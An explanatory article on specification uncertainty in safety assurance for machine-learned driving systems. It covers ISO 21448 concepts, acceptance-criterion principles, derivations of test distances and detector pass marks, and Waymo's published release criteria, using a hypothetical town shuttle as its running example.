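# Specification uncertainty in automated systems: acceptance criteria, operating conditions and disagreement about acceptable risk

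## How a system that learns from data is judged acceptably safe

Specification uncertainty means not fully knowing, or not agreeing on, what a system must do, in which conditions, and how much risk is acceptable. It is a problem in safety engineering, which aims to show before release that a machine will not hurt people too often or too badly. Engineers have always struggled to write down everything a complex system should do. Machine learning makes this harder because developers use it mostly for tasks that nobody can spell out as rules, such as recognising a person in a camera image. Most of the research concerns automated driving.

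A town might want to run a small driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital. The shuttle's cameras feed a detector, a neural network trained on street images in which people had marked every pedestrian. When the detector finds someone in the way, the shuttle brakes. Before the shuttle carries passengers, its developer has to persuade the town, and probably a regulator, that it is safe enough. When the project starts, it is not settled how safe the shuttle must be, on which streets and in what weather, or who decides. Some of these questions are still open when the shuttle is ready to run.

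### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Vehicle engineers take most of their safety vocabulary from two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): ISO 26262, on malfunctions, and ISO 21448, on systems that cause harm while working as built. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lays out how the definitions build on one another. Harm is physical injury to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a shuttle that drives too fast to stop for someone stepping off the kerb. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This last definition sets no numerical limit, and because it depends on people's judgment, an engineer cannot determine whether the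 shuttle is safe by examining only the shuttle.

Some risk always remains after the developer has taken every safety measure, and engineers call it residual risk. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that on public roads it cannot fall to zero, because developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet. Somebody therefore has to set an acceptance criterion, which states when the residual risk is small enough. According to ISO (2022), the criterion can be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour, or a principle, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. It is paired with a validation target, which is a measurable pass mark such as an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behaviour. Turning a principle into a defensible number takes a lot of work and several contestable choices.

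The developer presents all this in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. The shuttle's safety case would include test results and the reasoning for why results from a test track apply to the road past the hospital. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, ties the meaning of "acceptable" to the safety case, and Koopman and Widen note that this makes the author of the case responsible for defining "safe". Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of confidence that such an argument is complete and valid. A shuttle may be quite safe even if its safety case is poor, but the town would have no way to tell.

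Every safety case applies within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developers designed the system. The shuttle's might include certain streets, daylight, rain but no snow, and a top speed. In older systems a human usually enforces such limits, such as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that a vehicle without a driver has to enforce them itself. It should not set off in snow, and it needs an acceptably safe response if snow starts falling during a trip. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, warns that the component that checks for snow may itself be learned from data and make errors, which makes the limits harder to enforce.

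### A specification made partly of examples

An ordinary component has a written functional specification. For a brake controller, engineers can state what pressure each command should produce and then test whether it does. They cannot write such a specification for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can state in terms of pixel values what makes an image contain a pedestrian. Developers instead supply labelled images, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels.

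The National Academies report concludes that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible input, let alone every camera image paired with every scan from a laser range sensor. For inputs the examples leave out, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way. A system can also learn something from the examples that nobody intended. The report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a pattern it had picked up from the training pictures.

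Training data are only part of the specification, though. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, accepts that developers can't list every correct output for all but trivial tasks, and proposes that they set limits on the errors instead. Even for a plain requirement like "detect a pedestrian in the road", someone has to decide which characteristics define a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the shuttle can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Burton adds limits on sensitivity to small changes, such as in lighting or sensor noise, and on stated confidence, so that about 80% of all detections made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

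The shuttle therefore has two specifications, a short written one and a huge one implicit in the images, and they can conflict. For example, the written one may list wheelchair users as pedestrians while hardly any of the images show one.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle's intended function is safe and covers hazards that arise when a broken sensor or a software bug makes the vehicle deviate from it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise without any such fault. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The system works as built, but someone behind it may get hurt. The standard applies to systems ranging from driver assistance to full automation. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists a revision at the working-draft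 stage since July 2026, so some definitions may change.

In ISO's causal model, a weakness in the system goes unnoticed until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance of the scenario, exposes it and hazardous behaviour follows. The weakness can be a specification insufficiency (ISO's phrase is "insufficiency of specification"), meaning a missing, wrong or incomplete statement of what the system should do. It can also be a performance insufficiency, a limit on how well the system meets its specification.

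Nolte and colleagues describe a specification insufficiency that closely fits the shuttle. A vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step into the road between two of them. The ODD lists pedestrians and parked vehicles, but nobody specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas that can contain pedestrians. The triggering condition is a person in such an area. The vehicle follows its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. A sharper camera would not help the shuttle here, since no camera sees through a van. The specification needs a requirement to allow for people who might be there. Once the engineers add it, the training set must also contain labelled hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues stress that the original gap has nothing to do with machine learning, and a shuttle with hand-written rules would have driven into the same situation at the same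 speed.

Suppose the specification does require the detector to find pedestrians in heavy rain, but the detector misses a man under a large dark umbrella. This is a performance insufficiency, because the requirement was right and the detector fell short of it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis of failures in driving automation, explains that the triggering condition for a missed object includes both the object and whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. In this example, it may have taken both the rain and the umbrella to cause the miss.

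The difference matters most for testing. Engineers who derive their tests from the specification can catch the failure involving the man with the umbrella, because they are required to test in rain. The same tests will miss the one involving the parked van, because they cover only what the requirements cover. The distinction is less clear for learned components. If the detector missed the umbrella because no training image contained one, the failure looks like poor performance, but Burton and Herd would also count the gap in the dataset as a specification insufficiency, located in the implicit specification. That seems reasonable, although a developer who sees only the missed detection cannot tell which kind of failure it was.

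ISO also sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the function until the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptable. Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so developers need statistical testing to argue that the combined risk from them is low enough. The scenario with the pedestrian behind the van starts out unknown and hazardous. It becomes known when an engineer thinks of it or someone gets hit, and stops being hazardous once the shuttle slows down beside parked vehicles.

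Reichenbächer and colleagues repeat a caution from the standard that the size of each category reflects the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team can turn hundreds of unknown scenarios into known ones and barely reduce the danger if the one it missed happens every morning outside a school. Koopman and Widen's more basic reservation is that ISO 21448 allows for gaps in specifications but presumes that developers can make them complete enough before deployment. The National Academies report gives some reason to doubt this for open environments, where unknown scenarios keep arising because new kinds of objects and vehicles appear even inside the ODD.

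### The semantic gap

Even careful people write incomplete specifications. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. Intentions are partly unspoken, often ambiguous, and more varied than any written specification. The paper traces the gap to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

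The transfer of decisions is perhaps the least obvious of these causes. A bus driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down because a child may follow it, without needing a written instruction to do so. The town surely intends its shuttle to slow down too, but with no driver, the written requirements or the data must cover this case, and it may well be missing from both.

With machine learning, developers can give a system examples of good behaviour instead of describing it, but they must then show that the learned behaviour matches what they intended. Burton and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that may give a region of one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it may rate the same object 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. Developers can reduce the mismatch between intended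 and learned behaviour by limiting what the system has to handle, for instance by keeping the vehicle to a mapped area and mild weather, but this makes the vehicle less useful. A shuttle on one fixed route is an existing example of this trade-off.

### The safety contract

Burton and Herd, building on earlier work by Burton and others, express the whole task as a contract between a learned model and its surroundings:

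$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Here $I$ is the input space, the set of all inputs the model could receive, and $i$ is a single input. $A$ stands for the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the system, $M(i)$ for the model's output, and $G$ for the guarantee. The formula means that for every input that meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantee. For the shuttle, $i$ might be one camera image, $A$ might be that it is daylight and the lens is clean, and $G$ might be that the detector marks every pedestrian within braking distance.

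No realistic detector keeps this contract for every input, and no one could check it if one did. The usable version asks how probable it is that the model keeps the contract. Burton writes it out as follows (with slightly different symbols):

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M(i))} P_{\mathrm{ODD}}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P_{\mathrm{ODD}}(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

$P_{\mathrm{ODD}}$ is the input distribution, which gives the probability of each input occurring in real operation. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all inputs that meet the assumptions $A$, and the numerator adds up only those for which the model also meets the guarantee $G$. The fraction is therefore the probability that $G$ holds, given $A$. In this formula, the acceptance criterion $AC$ is the minimum value allowed for that probability, so the tolerated failure rate is $1 - AC$.

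The formula excludes inputs that violate the assumptions from both sums, so a developer can raise the score by narrowing $A$ without improving the detector. If the assumptions exclude snow, failures in snow do not lower the score, which is why it matters that the shuttle really does stay off the road when it snows. The formula also does not account for severity, so a missed pedestrian at walking pace counts the same as one at full speed unless the developers write separate guarantees for them. Burton expects different safety goals to need different guarantees, or at least different thresholds.

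Specification uncertainty can enter the formula through nearly every symbol. The guarantee and the criterion may be incomplete. Developers have to translate a goal like avoiding collisions into measurable properties, such as the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds. Burton and Herd observe that the right properties depend on how the model tends to fail, which may become apparent only in testing or operation. If the shuttle's guarantee covers only the detection of real pedestrians, the detector could satisfy it fully and still mistake shadows for people, causing the shuttle to brake hard and throw standing passengers to the floor.

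Developers may also know too little about the input space and its distribution. Burton states that no one can perfectly characterise $P_{\mathrm{ODD}}$ for a system as complex as automated driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. If a detector fails only in fog, the same network will perform well in a dry inland town and badly on a foggy coast, so developers need to know how often fog occurs to work out the failure rate. Their knowledge also goes out of date as streets change and people adapt their behaviour to driverless vehicles.

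Finally, the people concerned may disagree about $AC$, although the formula has only one symbol for it. Burton and Herd list competing objectives and differing definitions of acceptable residual risk among the causes of specification insufficiencies. The shuttle's operator might be content with a vehicle that does as well as an average bus driver. Parents along the route might want it to do far better than that near the school, and might also want a different guarantee. The same shuttle, with the same evidence, would then be acceptable to one group and not to the other. More test data will not directly settle this, because the two groups may agree on all the facts.

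The choice of criterion changes how much the developers need to know. Burton notes that the lower the failure rate they must demonstrate, the more exact their estimate of it has to be. Under a lenient criterion, they could use a rough estimate of how often fog comes down on the station road. If the parents' stricter criterion is adopted, the verdict may depend on that frequency.

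## From a principle of acceptable risk to a pass mark for a learned component

Because an engineer cannot test for "acceptable risk" directly, the shuttle's developer has to turn it into a tolerable rate of harm, then into a tolerable rate of dangerous behaviour by the vehicle, and finally into a score that the pedestrian detector must reach on a set of images. Standards bodies and researchers have published methods for each step, but every method needs at least one number or assumption that it does not supply. Many of these numbers are multiplied together, so one generous estimate can make the result wrong even when the testing was careful.

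### Four principles that give different limits

ISO 21448 lists four principles from which a developer may derive an acceptance criterion, and it permits others.

Under "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the developer keeps reducing the risk until the cost of the next reduction would be unreasonable for what it achieves. Engineers normally also set a fixed maximum risk, because the lowest risk that is reasonably achievable may still be too high. What is reasonably practicable changes with technology, so if good thermal cameras become cheap, a shuttle without one may stop being acceptable.

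The principle "at least as good as existing systems", often shortened to GAMAB from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in use. It suits a new metro line, which has many predecessors, but is harder to apply to a learned function that no earlier machine performed.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) compares the new risk with the risk of death that people already face. Under this principle, a technical system may add only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group with the lowest rate.

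Positive risk balance (PRB) compares the system with human drivers. The system should prevent more harm than it causes, so that people are safer on average with it than without it.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that all four need a benchmark. Depending on the principle, a developer might use mortality or traffic statistics, the criteria of an established system, an estimate of the harm the new system prevents, or a study of what further safety measures would involve. ISO leaves the choice of principle to the developer, who must also take account of any relevant legislation.

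The choice of principle can greatly change the permitted death rate. In an example with invented figures, the town's shuttles cover 100,000 km a year among 2,000 people who ride in them or walk along the route. If the town lets a technical system add one death per 100,000 people per year, MEM allows 0.02 deaths a year, or one per 5 million km. If human drivers on the same streets kill one person per 10 million km, PRB is twice as strict as MEM. If the minibus service that the shuttles replace kills one person per 20 million km, GAMAB is four times as strict as MEM.

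If the service grows to 1 million km a year among the same 2,000 people, the MEM limit tightens to one death per 50 million km. It becomes the strictest of the three because it caps each person's yearly risk however far the shuttles drive. The PRB and GAMAB limits do not change. ALARP gives no figure until someone has priced the next improvement, and it may then require a €5,000 sensor on a shuttle that already meets the other limits.

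Even when everyone agrees on the principle, someone has to choose the statistics used to apply it. In *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance*, Madala, Erdos and colleagues (2024) ask whether US national crash figures, which come from about 276 million vehicles, apply to a fleet of 100. A hundred vehicles on a few routes will not drive the national mix of motorways, country roads and city streets, so the national average may be too lenient or too strict for them.

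### The emergency-braking example

The annexes of ISO 21448 contain a worked derivation for automatic emergency braking, which Betschinske and colleagues set out step by step. The hazardous behaviour is braking when nothing is in the way, because the driver behind may not stop in time. The standard uses human drivers as the benchmark, so the system must not brake in this way more often than they cause rear-end collisions.

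The average distance between these collisions is

$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

where $M$ is the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year and $A$ is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. ISO suggests taking the upper bound of $M$ and the lower bound of $A$, which makes $B$ as long, and the criterion as strict, as the statistics allow.

The developer can then adjust the result. A safety factor $\kappa_1$, greater than 1, makes the criterion stricter than the benchmark. Another factor, less than 1, corrects for collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake, and the developer has to estimate it, for example by simulation. With the safety factor alone, the accepted rate of harm is

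$$A_H = \frac{1}{\kappa_1 B}$$

The comparison behind this formula is debatable. It counts every unnecessary braking as a collision, which is strict because often nobody is close behind. It also assumes that the system prevents every rear-end collision, and this makes it lenient, since no such system does. Betschinske and colleagues read the comparison as an application of PRB, although ISO names no principle in the example.

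To get from $A_H$ to a test, the developer assumes that unnecessary brakings follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate per kilometre. If the true rate is exactly $A_H$, the chance of driving a distance $\tau$ without a single one is $e^{-A_H\tau}$. The developer decides how small this chance of passing by luck must be, calls it $\alpha$, and solves for the distance:

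$$\tau = -\frac{\ln(\alpha)}{A_H}$$

The confidence level is $1-\alpha$. (In ISO's version $\alpha$ stands for the confidence itself, so the formula there has $\ln(1-\alpha)$.)

For one collision per 3.85 million km, a safety factor of 1 and 95% confidence, the car has to drive about 11.5 million km without once braking unnecessarily, since $-\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly 3. Burton and co-authors report 11.6 million. A safety factor of 2 halves $A_H$ and so doubles the distance.

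| Confidence | Distance with safety factor 1 | Distance with safety factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 3.9 million km | 7.7 million km |
| 95% | 11.5 million km | 23.1 million km |
| 99% | 17.7 million km | 35.5 million km |

ISO requires a safety factor of at least 1 but sets no confidence level, so a developer can choose any row of this table that they can defend. Betschinske and colleagues give the confidence in ISO's example as 67% and calculate that 99% would take 4.6 times the distance. However, that factor is correct for a starting confidence of 63%, where $-\ln(\alpha)$ equals 1 and the test distance is $1/A_H$.

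Here, 95% confidence means that a system worse than the limit will pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that has passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, and passing gives little information about how good the system is.

Good systems can also fail the test. A car that brakes unnecessarily at half the accepted rate has about a 22% chance of completing 11.5 million km without an event, and even a car with a tenth of the accepted rate fails about a quarter of the time. After a failure, the developer cannot just keep driving until the average improves, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. The developer could plan from the start to allow one event, but the required distance then rises to about 18 million km. Engineers have proposed many ways to shorten the drive, though Betschinske and colleagues found none that could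 fully replace it.

The Poisson assumption may not hold when the system contains a learned detector, because the detector's errors may be neither independent nor evenly spread over the distance driven. For example, a detector that mistakes the shadow of a particular bridge for an obstacle will do so every sunny morning, and a test fleet that never passes the bridge will not find the error.

### From a rate of harm to a rate of hazardous behaviour

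Most unnecessary brakings hurt nobody. ISO therefore also shows how to convert the accepted rate of harm into a higher accepted rate of the hazardous behaviour, $R_{HB}$:

$$A_H = R_{HB}\cdot P(E\mid HB)\cdot P(C\mid E)\cdot P(S\mid C)$$

$P(E\mid HB)$ is the probability of exposure, which here means that another vehicle is close enough behind to hit the car when it brakes unnecessarily. $P(C\mid E)$ is the probability that the people involved cannot control the situation, which here means that the driver behind brakes too late. $P(S\mid C)$ is the probability that the resulting collision is severe enough to count as the harm in question.

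Suppose these probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 (again invented). Their product is 0.01, so the car is allowed to brake for nothing once per 38,500 km, 100 times as often as under the original comparison. The failure-free test needed for 95% confidence falls from 11.5 million km to about 115,000 km, which a dozen test cars could drive in a month.

All of that saving comes from three estimates. If the developer assumed that drivers behind brake too late in 10% of cases and the true figure is 30%, a system that exactly meets its limit will cause three times the accepted harm. Betschinske and colleagues note that the formula doesn't include confidence levels for the individual probabilities, so the result doesn't show which ones were guessed and which were carefully measured.

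Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) raise more basic objections in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. Strictly, the last probability should be $P(S\mid C,E,HB)$, because the severity of a crash can also depend on what the vehicle did and what was around it. The formula also treats one behaviour as the only cause of the harm, although several behaviours usually have to share the accepted rate. Finally, ISO's example takes the three probabilities as known from field data, even though they depend on the system the developer is building.

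Their example is plates of ice on a truck's roof. An automated car may fail to detect the ice and follow too closely, or it may detect the ice falling and swerve in a way that nobody specified properly. In both cases the ice can hit the car and injure the people inside. If the developer allows each behaviour the full accepted rate, the car can cause twice the accepted harm. How often the car follows a truck also depends on the car, since one that works only in traffic jams, or drives mostly on motorways, will follow trucks more often than one that does neither.

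The same applies to the shuttle. The chance that a pedestrian it fails to detect is in its path depends on the route and speed its developer chose, so the developer cannot simply take this figure from statistics about ordinary buses.

Putze and colleagues propose adding up all the known chains of events that lead to a harm $H$:

$$P(H)\le\sum_{T,B,E}P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T)$$

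Each chain starts with a triggering condition $T$, such as ice on a truck, which leads to a hazardous behaviour $B$ and then a hazardous event $E$, in which the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it could hurt someone. The sum over chains may overstate the risk because it counts a case twice if two chains occur together, but overstating the risk is safer than understating it.

A bigger concern is that the sum includes only chains that somebody has identified. Putze and colleagues have to assume that the harm arises in no other way. If nobody has thought of the pedestrian between the parked vans, the sum omits the risk to her, however large it is.

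*STEAM & MoSAFE* describes a way to set separate limits for different scenarios. The developer estimates how often a type of scenario occurs and then limits the probability of hazardous behaviour within it. The crossing outside the hospital could have its own limit, which would have to be low because the shuttle passes it dozens of times a day. The developer still has to decide how to divide the total accepted risk among the scenarios, because the arithmetic works for any division.

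A developer can also avoid most of these calculations. Putze and colleagues found that ISO's binding clauses on evaluating hazards, triggering conditions and validation allow a developer to assess every risk qualitatively. In the initial screening, a hazardous event needs an acceptance criterion unless its severity or controllability rating is zero, and exposure has no effect. They see this as a step back from ISO 26262, which grades severity, controllability and exposure, and they criticise ISO for giving no general reason for leaving exposure out. Civil aviation is much more definite, requiring any failure with catastrophic consequences to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours.

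### Why recall is not the chance of missing a pedestrian

Suppose the shuttle's developer now has a limit on how often the vehicle may fail to brake for a pedestrian. The people who train the detector often measure something different, called recall, which is the share of pedestrians in the test images that the detector finds. A detector with a recall of 0.9 misses one in ten, but this does not mean that the shuttle overlooks one pedestrian in ten on the road, because its camera takes many pictures of each person as the shuttle approaches.

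If a detector has a recall of 0.9, the chance that a vehicle overlooks a pedestrian still depends on whether the detector's misses are independent. Suppose the vehicle takes 12 images of a man at the kerb while there is still time to brake, and overlooks him only if the detector misses him in all 12. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is $0.1^{12}$, or one in a trillion. But the detector may be missing him because of his dark umbrella, which he holds throughout the approach. In the extreme case, the detector finds a given person in every image or in none, and the chance of overlooking him is one in ten.

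*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the car detected the vehicle ahead more often, but raising the detection rate above about 75% made no further difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

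One reason is that most vehicles do not act on single images. Tracking software retains an object for a while after the detector loses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops the car after 9 consecutive misses and 5 more lead to a crash. Each miss lowers recall by the same amount, whether it occurs alone, which is harmless in this scenario, or in a run of 14 that ends in a collision.

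*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, proposes a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors using the probabilities of errors in single images. The formula can differ between conditions because the relationship between single errors and sequences can change. Errors in position can be dangerous as well as missed detections. If the detector repeatedly puts an oncoming car in slightly the wrong place, the vehicle may misjudge that car's speed and turn left in front of it.

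A simpler solution is to set two limits. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, has one limit on misses in single images and another on misses within sequences of five images.

Traffic matters too, since a missed object is dangerous only if the vehicle is about to hit it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) combines the rate of severe perception errors on a motorway with the probability that the traffic is in a dangerous state when one occurs. In this model, severe misses would have to be rarer than 10⁻⁴ for the vehicle to go as long between severe accidents as human drivers do. That result assumes misses are equally likely at all speeds, which may not be quite true.

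### Connecting vehicle safety to model performance

ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's separate specification for AI in road vehicles, is a plausible place to look for this connection. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists ISO's recommended starting points for a component's safety requirements, including the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its input space, safety analyses, and any weaknesses found in operation.

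*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle-level criterion down into error rates allocated to the AI component. It argues that this has not happened for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 for such a vehicle therefore still has to work out or choose those error rates first.

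*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called AMLAS, in which the developer has to justify the breakdown in writing as part of the safety case. In its example, a car has to recognise stop signs. Engineers first decide how many signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful and competent human driver. They combine this with the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to get a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. They then consider how many images the camera takes of each sign, how many detections the decision software needs, and how far from the sign the car must recognise it to stop comfortably.

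Paterson and colleagues conclude from this that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the images that contain one within 80 metres. For the people who train the network, they translate this requirement into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a common score that combines missed objects, false detections, and how closely the detector's boxes fit the objects.

The process makes the developer's reasoning visible but does not supply the numbers. Paterson and colleagues give no figure for the tolerable number of missed signs and no calculation that derives 95% from such a figure. To check that 0.90 is good enough, they suggest an expert review or a simulation of a system that just meets the requirements. They also warn that a single score can rarely define safe performance, so they probably use one here to simplify the example.

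Another of their requirements is that the probability of the detector reporting a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% per image. If the camera takes ten images a second, a detector close to this limit would report a false sign about every ten seconds. Whether the car brakes depends on how many detections the decision software requires before braking.

The most complete calculation comes from aviation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing and warns the crew. Because the pilots are also looking out, a failed warning counts as minor, and US guidance allows minor failures at a rate of one per 1,000 flight hours. After analysing everything else that could go wrong, Pai allows the learned component to fail to confirm a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations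 ($2\times10^{-4}$).

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot's reaction time and the braking distance use up about 66 metres of this, which leaves a little over a second, enough for 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so the warning fails if there are 7 or more misses. If the detector misses the sign in any one image with probability $p$, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

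$$P(\text{no confirmation})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The sum reaches the full budget when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, where the sum is about $5\times10^{-5}$, which requires a recall of at least 0.9. The developer needs at least 26,393 independent samples to estimate the miss rate with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the error exceeds 0.012.

The pass mark depends on the rule of 6 detections out of 12, which is a design choice. The detector could miss the sign in up to 17.7% of images if 5 detections were enough, but only 8.7% if the software required 7. A looser rule makes the pass mark easier to meet, but it also makes the system more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

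The independence assumption is the weaker point. Pai concedes that consecutive images from the same video are not independent, but argues that developers can still use the assumption to set the requirement, provided they verify the component on realistic, correlated images. The argument depends heavily on this condition. Suppose that 1% of signs are so faded that the detector never detects them, and that it detects the others in 91% of images. Its recall is 0.9, so it passes. Yet it fails to warn the crew about at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the budget.

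A recall of 0.9 therefore cannot replace the original objective, and developers also have to test whole approaches against the original budget. By the same reasoning as in the braking example, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability per approach is at most $2\times10^{-4}$. That budget is for a warning whose failure counts as minor. The shuttle's developer would presumably need to show a much lower probability of missing a pedestrian.

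In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) include how long errors persist as part of their calculation. Their system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway, and the probability that the car leaves its safe area must be below $10^{-8}$ per hour. From this limit, they derive the requirement that the error in the car's estimated sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images, with a failure probability of $4.7\times10^{-9}$ per hour.

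For the network that detects the lane markings, they assume that errors tend to persist from one image to the next, and model this with an amplification factor of 1.05. They then require the cumulative probability of failure over 143 images to stay below $6\times10^{-10}$, which gives a minimum accuracy of 97.3%. They don't apply this model to errors that occur every time the network receives a certain kind of input. The developers have to remove those errors, because they are not acceptable at any probability.

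However, Shahbeigi and colleagues finally set the accuracy requirement at 88.9%. They say they balanced the calculated value against protective measures elsewhere in the system and the results of offline tests, but they do not show how. The change roughly quadruples the tolerated share of errors, from 2.7% to 11.1%. They still use the stricter 2.7% to derive their limits on recall (above 0.910) and on precision, the share of detections that are correct (above 0.995).

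The relaxation may well be justified, since the lane tracker can bridge short gaps. But the final figure appears to follow from $10^{-8}$ per hour, although a factor of four came from a judgement. This is a fair criticism of a paper meant to make requirements traceable, but readers can make it only because Shahbeigi and colleagues published the intermediate value.

A pass mark also applies only in the conditions where the developer has checked it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) studies a detector for laser scans that discards detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A threshold that meets its target in one condition may not meet it in another, so developers have to test it in each condition with enough independent scans or recorded sequences. In one case, the detector used a threshold carried over from other conditions and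 accepted a wrong detection that it would have rejected with a threshold chosen for the actual conditions.

Shahbeigi and colleagues deal with this by dividing the ODD into partial domains, such as sun and rain, and attaching the requirements to each. A single average can hide poor performance in one domain. If the shuttle's detector has a recall of 0.92 in dry weather and 0.7 in rain, it still scores about 0.91 on a test set in which one image in 20 shows rain, and so passes a limit of 0.9. In rain, under Pai's rule of 6 out of 12, it would fail to confirm about one pedestrian in 26, even if its misses were independent.

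## What safety acceptance criteria leave out

The shuttle could pass its tests in every kind of weather, meet every limit its developer derived, and still behave in ways the town would not accept. One possible reason is that the developer left out a type of harm. The limits cover people the shuttle hits or throws to the floor. If it gets stuck in the hospital's ambulance entrance, a patient may get worse while the ambulance waits, but the number of collisions per kilometre stays the same.

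The developer may also have failed to specify a behaviour that the shuttle needs. For example, the requirements might cover in detail how to avoid hitting a pedestrian but not what to do in the seconds after hitting one.

An overall injury rate does not show who bears the risk. Suppose the old minibuses injured eight passengers and two pedestrians over some distance, and the shuttles injure one passenger and five pedestrians over the same distance. Injuries fall from ten to six, so the shuttles are safer overall than the service they replace and satisfy GAMAB. But they injure pedestrians, who did not choose to ride, two and a half times as often.

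Finally, a criterion may have no agreed threshold. Everyone in the town may agree that the shuttle must not unreasonably delay emergency vehicles, but the operator would set the limit at 30 seconds and the fire brigade at five. Until they agree on a figure, no test can show that the shuttle has met the criterion.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

The robotaxi company Waymo has published an unusually detailed list of what it checks before a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria, which fall into four groups according to what they measure.

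| What is measured | Criterion | How Waymo judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and dangerous encounters | Collision avoidance testing | Compares the system with a model driver in conflicts that other road users start |
| | Predicted collision risk | Compares predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, with a human benchmark |
| | Vulnerable road user interactions | Reviews behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
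| | High severity assessment | Checks performance in foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conduct in traffic | Impeded progress | Compares improper stops, strandings and slowing with target rates |
| | Rules of the road compliance | Scores tests of traffic rules and compares violations with targets |
| Handling of hazards and faults | System safety | Checks that engineers have analysed the hazards and put the resulting requirements in place |
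| | Cybersecurity | Assesses how easily attackers could get in and what harm they could do |
| | Verification and validation | Tests each requirement and assesses the risk from any that do not pass |
| | Conservative severity estimates | Ranks software bugs by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Tracks risks that stay above "very low" and sets deadlines for resolving them |
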